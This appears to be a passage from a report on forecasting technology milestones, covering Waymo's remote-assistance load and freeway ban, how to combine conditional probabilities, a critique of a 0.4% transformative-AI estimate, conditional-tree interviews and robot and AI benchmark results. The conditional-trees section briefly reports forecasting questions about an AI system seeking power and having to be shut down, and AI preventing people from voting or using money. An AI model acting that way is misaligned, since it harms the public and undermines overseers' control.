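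Those cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver is needed for the whole ride and the wait before it. So Waymo has removed nearly all the driver's labour, although this count leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

California publishes figures on how often the cars need help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Brooks reported a belief that cars needed help every few miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car might receive advice without stopping, but the official number should carry more weight.

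If the whole fleet needed help at California's rate, its four million miles a week would produce about 117 stops an hour. That is fewer than two an hour for each worker on duty, which seems to leave plenty of spare capacity.

But requests don't always arrive evenly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

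If half of those 7,000 crossings had produced a request within five hours, one city would have generated 700 requests an hour, six times the normal national load estimated above. A company can't safely set staffing from the average if one event can stop a thousand cars at once. Household robots would create the same staffing problem if they all needed help after a faulty software update.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was small, and that it would give cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. Brooks objects that the change solves a staffing problem by removing a safety check. Whether he is right depends on whether the cars can now judge dark junctions well enough alone, and fewer requests wouldn't prove that they can.

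Other failures need a person at the scene. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. It has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars, so the public pays for some of the help.

Remote advice also has risks. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies set their own limits for the delay between a car and its remote helper. They all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office reported that a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

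### Rare situations, maps and permits

A situation that occurs once in 100,000 miles might never appear in a demonstration, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it about 40 times a week. In November 2025, for example, Brooks saw a Waymo try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck whose driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road. Brooks stood in front of the car to stop it. Most human drivers would have understood what was happening and turned round.

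Freeway construction has caused Waymo more trouble. It began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

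California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction zone incidents had happened despite corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It also had to fix cars that passed stopped school buses or drove into flooded streets.

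Regulators can therefore expand or restrict a company's permission to operate. In August, another California regulator had approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties. Cruise never recovered from its own setback. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle, and Cruise wasn't fully open about its safety problems. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. A forecast for self-driving cars needed to allow for a leading company losing its service altogether.

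Maps turned out to be less of an obstacle. Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). But *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the service grew from five US cities at the end of 2025 to 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026. Mapping seems to limit how fast a taxi service can expand from city to city, but it could be a gating condition for a private car that must drive anywhere its owner wants.

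### Can each car pay for itself?

Brooks put Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million in January 2026. Waymo had 3,000 cars the following month, so that is roughly $117,000 per car per year, or $320 a day. This revenue has to cover the vehicle and its sensors, electricity, cleaning, repairs and remote help. A forecaster would need the full cost of owning and running each car to know whether it does.

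Empty driving makes a robotaxi service harder to run at a profit. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparation for new areas. The rate of stops for remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, so empty miles add to the cost of that help without bringing in fares.

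### The delay and the success

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77.

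Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and Quartz reports that the research was peer reviewed. The result depends on a good estimate of human crash rates. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The benchmark also includes only surface streets, so the 95% figure doesn't cover the freeways where California has banned the cars. Still, the benchmark would have to be very wrong to erase the difference.

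Total accidents can rise even as driving gets safer. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, while its own analysis of federal data shows that crashes per mile are falling.

By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas, more than the ten cities it had planned for that year but far short of the 50 in Brooks's prediction. The June recall suggests a fleet of at least nearly 3,900 cars. Earlier in the year, the company reported over 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024.

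Urmson's son is now about 22, and most Americans his age still need a driving licence. But Waymo now offers some teenagers the freedom Urmson had in mind. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that from December 2026, children as young as 13 can ride without an adult in eight cities if a parent links their accounts.

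## How do several conditions combine into one date?

A robotaxi company entering a new city needs a map, a permit and a fleet. If it can work on all three at once, the service starts when the slowest of them is ready. If the regulator won't consider a permit until the company has tested its map, the map and permit times are added together. And if the company can either apply for a permit or buy a local firm that already has one, the date depends on the quicker option.

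In symbols, if A and B are the times that two pieces of work take, the milestone takes:

- max(A, B) if it needs both and people can work on them in parallel;
- A + B if it needs both and the second can't start until the first is finished;
- min(A, B) if either one is enough.

Most projects mix these. Suppose a home robot needs better hands (four years) and better software (six years), followed by two years of safety testing, and that a rival design would take nine years in all. Then:

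T = min(max(4, 6) + 2, 9) = 8 years

Finishing the hands a year early doesn't change the date, because the software still takes six years, but finishing the software a year early brings the date forward by a year. If the software slips by five years, the date slips by only one, because the rival design is ready first.

These rules work for actual times, but a forecaster has only estimates, and applying the rules to median dates can give the wrong answer. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving each of two problems in any five-year period, and the two outcomes are independent. The median wait for each problem alone is five years.

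| What the milestone needs | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Either problem solved | 2.5 years |
| One particular problem solved | 5 years |
| Both solved, working in parallel | 8.9 years |
| Both solved, one after the other | 12.1 years |

A milestone that needs both solutions has to wait for whichever problem takes longer, so its median is later than five years, the larger of the two medians. The milestone has an even chance only once each problem has a 71% chance of being solved (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5), which takes 8.9 years. If work on the second problem can't start until the first is solved, adding their medians gives ten years. That is also too short, because a problem can be solved at most five years before its median but decades after it.

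### Several conditions and one deadline

It is often easier to fix a year and ask how likely each condition is to hold by then. If the conditions are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, the probability that all of them hold is the product:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding by 2030, the chance that all three hold by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For an even chance of all three, each needs a probability of about 79%, the cube root of 0.5. With ten conditions, each needs about 93%. A forecaster can therefore be right that each condition will probably hold by 2030 and still greatly overestimate the chance of reaching the milestone by then.

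Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them hold, because conditions in AI and robotics are rarely independent. The same investors fund robot hands and software, and a better training method may help with several problems at once. The chance that all the conditions hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, but it can come close if they tend to hold or fail together.

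### Will a home robot arrive by 2032?

The milestone at the start of this report was a company selling households a robot that tidies an unfamiliar home with no remote operator. Suppose the main route to it has four gating conditions. The robot must generalize to new homes, succeed reliably enough to need no operator, be safe around a family, and sell at a price households will pay. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each condition has a 60% chance of holding by the end of 2032.

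If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

Now suppose that they share a cause. In a fast world, robot learning keeps improving and money keeps flowing, so each condition has a 90% chance. In a slow world, learning stalls, investors leave, and each has a 30% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each condition still has a 60% chance overall, since that is the average of 90% and 30%. But the chance of all four is much higher:

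0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.008 ≈ 33%

The robot is likely in the fast world and almost impossible in the slow one. No single condition has become more likely, but the conditions are now more likely to be met together, which leaves fewer cases where the robot is safe and cheap but can't tidy.

We can get the same 33% by multiplying, if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The first condition has a 60% chance. If it holds, we are more likely to be in the fast world, so the second has a 75% chance. If both hold, the third has an 84% chance, and if all three hold, the fourth has an 88% chance. Multiplying these gives 33%, while using 60% for all four would give 13% again.

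There may also be a second route. An appliance maker could start from a robot vacuum cleaner and add a simple arm and conventionally programmed tidying skills. Suppose this has a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2032, counting all of its own conditions, and is independent of the first route. The milestone fails only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.332) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.668 × 0.8 ≈ 47%

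Assuming the two routes are independent makes the total too high, because a slow world would probably hurt the appliance maker too. If the second route had a 30% chance in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, it would still average 20%, but the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 43%. Shared causes raise the chance that all the conditions on one route hold, but lower the chance that a second route succeeds if the first fails.

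### Updating when one condition holds

Suppose the forecaster now learns that robots will generalize to new homes by the deadline. This removes one obstacle, and it is also evidence about which world she is in. That condition had a 90% chance in the fast world and 30% in the slow one, so the odds of a fast world triple, from 1:1 to 3:1:

P(fast world) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

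Three conditions remain on the first route:

0.75 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.3³ = 0.547 + 0.007 ≈ 55%

The first route's probability has risen from 33% to 55%. Dividing the old probability by the probability of the condition gives the new one (0.332 / 0.6 ≈ 0.55). This works for any necessary condition, whether or not the conditions are related, so learning that an unlikely condition has been met raises the forecast most. In the version with independent conditions, the same news would raise the forecast from 13% to 22%.

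In this calculation, she learns only that the condition will hold by 2032. If testers instead confirm in 2028 that it already holds, she has stronger evidence for the fast world, and her forecast should rise further.

An event can also change the forecast without being a condition for it. Suppose a large investment in robot factories in 2028 has a 90% chance in the fast world and 30% in the slow one, but the robot could arrive without it. If the investment happens, the probability of the first route rises from 33% to 49%, a smaller rise than before because all four conditions must still be met. If it doesn't happen, the probability of a fast world drops to 12.5% and that of the first route to 9%.

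*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. It describes two scenarios starting from the end of 2024. In the slow one, AI improves mainly at tasks with clear right answers, agents disappoint, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. In the fast one, AI generates its own training data, speeds up AI research, and benefits from a major breakthrough about once a year. Even in the fast scenario, according to the essay, such AI is unlikely before the end of 2028 without several further strokes of luck.

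Its indicators include progress on tasks without clear answers, agents that can work for hours in open settings such as the internet, and continued growth in spending on data centres. Spending has kept growing since then. This growth is evidence for the fast world only to the extent that it was less likely in the slow one. If it had a 90% chance in the fast world and an 80% chance in the slow one, it would barely change the odds.

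### Ten conditions for transformative AI

The fullest attempt to forecast AI this way is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, defined as under $25 an hour. The contest's judges had put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions.

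They multiplied ten probabilities, each meant to assume that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
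| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first five probabilities, which cover technology and production, multiply to about 1.1%. The last five, which cover events that could derail progress, multiply to 38%. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the first group, and the combined estimate would still be close to 1% if nothing could derail progress.

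The 16% estimate matters most. To reach it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AI will need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judged that chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years.

The milestone is also very demanding. A human-level AI wouldn't count if it cost too much to use for most jobs, and neither would an AI that could do all office work but no physical work.

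### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from the early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

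By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's online article *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump's win alone doesn't show that Silver's overall estimate of 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Silver's mistake was probably assuming that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth.

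Splitting the Trump forecast into two cases, like the fast and slow worlds, shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is 8%, five times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances. If he passes the first four, he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to the market's figure. I chose these numbers for illustration, but using them in 2015 would have required only admitting that Trump might be stronger than he looked.

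Arbital lists several ways in which estimates like Silver's go wrong:

- The forecaster uses probabilities that don't assume success at the earlier stages.
- She tries to assume it, but doesn't change her mind as much as she would if she saw it happen.
- She treats a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump had enough delegates by the fifth stage, so there was no convention fight to win.
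- She avoids numbers such as 95% because they seem overconfident.
- She wants a low answer, and so lists more stages.

A forecaster who cautiously lowers every estimate slightly can end up with a much lower combined probability. Ten conditions at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 70% give 3%, a reduction of almost three-quarters.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method at all, calling it "a doomed methodology". This goes too far. For any three events, it is always true that:

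P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B)

The errors are all in the numbers or the choice of events, and a forecaster can look for them. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* is a defence of staged estimates by someone who had used one to decide whether to have his body frozen after death in the hope of later revival. He wanted the probability to be high and had decided in advance what figure would make him sign up, so he had no motive to add stages. He argues that listing the steps makes people think them through and helps them avoid the usual over-optimism about plans. We would need evidence rather than algebra to know whether it also makes forecasts more accurate.

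The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that optimists can make the opposite mistake. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If each really has a 5% chance, that falls to 40%. If all ten depend on the same unsolved problem, such as robot hands with a sense of touch, the true figure may be little more than the chance of solving that problem.

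### Which objections to the 0.4% succeed?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's mistake in their essay. They agreed that multiplying ten numbers below 100% is almost bound to give a low answer, and asked whether their framework was a trick. They invited readers to replace their numbers, so we can test each objection by redoing the multiplication.

**Some steps overlap.** An algorithm that can learn nearly any human job in practice has already solved part of the second problem, learning fast enough, and perhaps part of the third, running cheaply enough. Multiplying all three may therefore count the same difficulty more than once. When conditions rise and fall together, the essay advises keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for the first three raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%. Also merging robots with chip production, which the essay mentions as a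 possibility, raises it to 2.8%. This objection is reasonable and could raise the answer sevenfold, but that doesn't bring it near the judges' range.

One objection is that the list of steps hides alternative routes to the milestone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. They admit to one strong assumption, that the AI will run on semiconductor chips powered by electricity. This is a good answer for most of the steps. Robots, for example, are necessary by definition because the milestone includes physical work.

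That answer is a poor one for the second condition, because AI needs to learn faster than humans only if the algorithms arrive too late to leave enough training time before 2043. If they arrived in 2028, an AI that learned as slowly as a person would have 15 years to train. The essay uses this reasoning in its longer forecast, where it drops the condition because AI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have plenty of time to train by 2100. If half of the 60% chance for the algorithms comes from early arrivals that don't need faster learning, the probability of the second condition rises from 40% to 70%, and the total from 0.4% to 0.7%.

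The last five conditions have the same problem, because the risk of a war or a depression before the milestone depends on how long the milestone takes to reach. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AI would probably come near the end of the period, and they tell readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce the risks of derailment substantially.

Several of the estimates differ a lot from what the two forecasters would have said without assuming the earlier steps. The forecasters assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They also assumed that it would face a higher risk of regulation and of war, since a country that saw a rival inventing such AI might attack. These adjustments are substantial, and some lower the final estimate, so it would be unfair to say that the forecasters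 repeated Silver's mistake of using estimates that aren't truly conditional.

As a further test, they apply the same list to 2100 and get 41%, so the framework can produce high numbers. But this shows only that they raise their estimates when there is more time, not that their estimates for 2043 rise enough when the earlier steps succeed. For example, if AI has become cheap enough to replace people at $25 an hour, progress has probably been fast, and the 60% for robots and 46% for chips may need to be much higher. This objection partly succeeds, though nobody can say how far without modeling what the conditions have in common.

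The more serious problem is with the 16% itself, not with how the steps combine. At the rate given earlier, 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,000 H100 chips. If every AI agent needed that many, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could have run only about 400 agents. Companies plainly run far more than that, and some of those agents can do software tasks that take a person days. They can't do nearly all human work, so they don't prove that transformative AI will be cheap. But the brain now looks like a poor guide to how much computing office work needs.

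Raising the 16% to 60% gives a total of 1.5%. Also merging the overlapping steps gives about 7%. If early algorithms also lift the second condition to 70%, as above, the total is about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. So 0.4% is probably too low, but the list is still useful because it shows which changes a forecaster has to defend to justify a much higher number. For a milestone this demanding, the forecaster would have to argue that robots will be cheap, chip production will expand hugely, and nearly two decades will pass without a serious interruption.

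### Finding the conditions that matter most

A forecaster can't research every condition equally well, so needs to know which ones would change her answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying them, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute. The paper applies the method to the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but it works for any distant event, including a dated milestone.

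They interviewed 24 people: 21 specialists in AI or existential risk, and three superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. Each interview took about an hour and went roughly like this:

1. The interviewee gave a probability for the final event.
2. She brainstormed things that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise her estimate.
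3. She picked the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate assuming that it had happened.
4. She did the same for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened.

The result is a conditional tree, in which each event leads to a new probability for the final one. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their tree produced one of the most valuable questions. The researchers then spent a lot of time turning vague ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped cut the list to 13, and then about 20 minutes on each of those.

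### Scoring a question

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty she expected the answer to remove. If p is her probability for the final event, her uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If q is the chance that the answer to the question is yes, the score is:

score = [H(p) − q × H(p if yes) − (1 − q) × H(p if no)] / H(p)

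A score of 100% means that the answer would settle the matter, and 0% means that it would change nothing.

On the first route to the home robot, the forecaster starts at 33%. Learning whether one of the four conditions holds takes her to 55% or to zero, and scores 35%. Learning about the factory investment takes her to 49% or 9%, and scores 16%. A condition can be necessary and still not be worth much research if she already expects it to hold. If the same 33% also depended on a fifth condition, such as a supply of batteries, that was 95% likely to hold, the milestone would be impossible without batteries, but finding out about them would score only 3%.

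An event that would change her mind completely also scores low if it almost never happens. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, perhaps partly because of the interview technique.

### What the trees produced

The researchers compared their questions with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among later questions, those from the interviews scored eleven times as high, but that gap could more easily have arisen by chance. Popular questions on these sites are often interesting in themselves and not meant as signs of something else, so they are fairly easy to outscore.

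The scores were low in absolute terms. The superforecasters' best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. Their second-best, which scored 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. The best of the popular questions scored 0.3%.

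These averages also hide a lot of disagreement. One superforecaster gave the 2030 event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That one answer accounted for about 3.1 of the 3.6 percentage points. A question about developers having to shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power scored only 1.6%, but that score was more stable when the researchers resampled the answers.

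The most informative question also depended on who was asked. Eleven specialists who were worried about AI answered some of the same questions. Their top choice was whether anyone would have built, by 2070, a capable AI system with good evidence of alignment, meaning that it does what people intend. That question scored 15% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. For a milestone such as the home robot, an engineer who worries about touch and an investor who worries about price might differ in the same way.

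The trees can also show how events combine without assuming that they are independent. The researchers took four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. If all four bad events happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. This avoids multiplying separate estimates, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question, reaching 1,024 for ten conditions.

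People found conditional forecasts difficult, and many gave answers that contradicted each other. Forecasters can catch some of these mistakes by checking that the probability of the final event is at least the probability of the earlier event times the probability of the final event if the earlier one happens. For example, someone might put the chance of a home robot by 2032 at 10%, the chance of cheap, tough hands at 50%, and the chance of the robot if those hands exist at 40%. These answers are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the robot has at least a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4).

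The samples were very small, and the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts. The first questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers could ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with the trees.

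## Do forecasts that name obstacles prove more accurate?

A list of conditions shows readers where to disagree with a forecast, but it can't make the forecast right. The best recent test of whether listing conditions helps involved household robots. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which listed 15 everyday tasks for robots, explained why they were hard, and gave rough dates for a few. He later described the list as partly a challenge and partly a prediction.

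At the time, developers trained robots mostly by demonstration. A person steered the robot through the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learned to copy it. Holson named four limits of robots trained this way:

- They had no force feedback at the wrists, so neither the operator nor the robot could feel how hard an arm was pushing.
- They could do little with their fingers except open and close them.
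- They had no sense of touch.
- Their movements were accurate only to about one to three centimetres, judging by the videos he had seen.

A robot can fold a towel despite all four limits, so Holson thought laundry videos made robots look more capable than they were. He chose tasks that he expected the limits to block. He set three tasks, for bronze, silver and gold medals, in each of five categories: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. The robot had to complete a task only once, but it had to work by itself in a single unedited video and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

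He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December 2025, and thought that hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview from 2026, he recalled expecting the easiest tasks to fall within a month or two and the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. (The shirt was evidently an exception.)

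On 22 December, about three and a half months after the challenge, Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing most of the tasks with simple two-fingered grippers. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. On average the robots got 72% of the way through a task, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of training data. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, according to Understanding AI.

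### Ten tasks, eleven or nine

Understanding AI counts ten completed tasks, and Scientific American counts eleven. The difference is probably the orange-peeling task. Holson wanted a robot to peel the orange by hand, which Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't do. The robot used a metal tool instead, which broke the rules, so the company left the task out of its own total.

A stricter judge could lower the count to nine. Under Holson's rules, someone drops a key ring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to get the right key into a lock without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson seems to have accepted this, but in January 2026 he noted in his second list of challenges, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, that nobody had yet done the original version one-handed.

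Other groups had completed two more tasks. In October, IHMC Robotics opened the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled up a pair of socks. That left three of the 15 tasks without a winner: the orange, the dress shirt and a self-closing door that the robot must push. Holson wrote that progress on the list had come about a year and three months sooner than he expected.

### Which of the named obstacles were real?

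Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints Holson's admission that he was wrong about force feedback, many-fingered hands and waterproofing. He was more accurate about two other obstacles he named.

| What Holson thought robots lacked | Task meant to need it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force feedback | Spread peanut butter, clean a window | Cameras were enough |
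| Hands with many dexterous fingers | Use a key, turn a sock inside out | A two-fingered gripper did both |
| Hands that can get wet | Clean peanut butter off the gripper | The robot did it |
| A strong hand small enough for a sleeve | Hang up a dress shirt | The gripper was too wide to try |
| Fingertips both strong and precise | Peel an orange | The gripper needed a tool |

To spread peanut butter, a robot needs to know roughly how hard the knife is pressing. Holson assumed it would need a force sensor for this. Physical Intelligence instead put cameras on the robot's wrists, close enough to the fingers to show the gripper's rubber bending and the knife squashing the bread. Holson's condition would have held if he had written that the robot must be able to judge how hard it is pressing, rather than that it needs force sensors, which are only one way to do this.

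His list also left out what seems to have mattered most, which was broad earlier training on a large collection of robot data. When Physical Intelligence repeated the task training with a standard vision-language model that lacked this earlier training, the model completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through them on average. The earlier training was probably a gating condition for learning these tasks from so little new data, and the company had met it by late 2025. Physical Intelligence ran this comparison itself, but it didn't choose the tasks.

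The predicted obstacles that did stop robots concerned the hand. Holson had written that it would be difficult to build a strong, dexterous hand that fits inside a sleeve, and Physical Intelligence did not attempt the shirt task because its gripper was too wide. The company says its next hardware should fix this. The obstacle to peeling an orange may already have been overcome. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported in April that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled one with robot hands and no tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence. If independent observers confirm that claim, the obstacle lasted about seven months.

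### From the video to the home

The results led Holson to revise his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He had expected even a useful demonstration to take much longer. He still sees reliability and safety as the biggest bottlenecks, so he didn't cut the estimate to one or two years. By his account, Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

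A success rate of 52% is far too low for household use. A robot asked to do five such tasks in a row would complete all five about 4% of the time (0.52⁵).

Generalization is also missing. Physical Intelligence trained its robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Holson says that a different sock, table or light might make it fail, and that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data. If one step covered most socks and tables, and the next covered most homes, the robot would need 80 hours of data for the first and 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, for the second, all for a single chore. Developers can avoid collecting most of this data only if what a robot learns from one chore carries over to others.

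Holson's second list also has 15 tasks, but they test different abilities. Catching an egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo require speed. Putting a fitted sheet on a mattress requires strength and reach. Putting a cover on a duvet took Holson almost five minutes, so a robot is allowed 46 minutes. He gave no dates for this list, and wrote that he felt less confident in his guesses than he used to.

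More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of these tasks. Most of the tasks on the first list were solved in half that time. The new obstacles may well be harder, but the lack of announcements is weak evidence of that, because companies may not have wanted the medals enough to collect the data.

Developers also still disagree about touch. In early 2026 Figure showed a robot performing 61 actions in a four-minute task, and credited its dexterity to touch sensors and cameras in its palms. The second list may require more than cameras, which were enough for most of the first.

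### Benchmarks that fell early

Forecasters have also overestimated how long AI would take to pass several software tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult math problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

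In May 2026, traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold gave a 4% chance that the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by the end of the year would be 90% or more (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). Their median forecast was in the high 60s. Four months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test in June. That version has 43 Tier 4 problems, but according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the main scores use only the 41 private ones. Solving 40 of those gives 97.6%. But the rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is too large for the corrections to explain more than a small part of it.

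OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI checked whether this helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign of an unfair advantage for that model.

AI systems improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which puts them in unfamiliar interactive environments and requires them to work out what to do. Leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's announcement gives only the model's 99.9% score with a custom adapter.

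The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast a best score of 14%, but AI reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the earlier benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Opinions vary a lot within these groups, though. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard by 2030.

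These results show that even well-informed people's sense of what is hard for AI has recently led them to predict dates that were too late. The results don't show that naming obstacles makes forecasts worse, because nobody compared forecasters who named obstacles with those who didn't.

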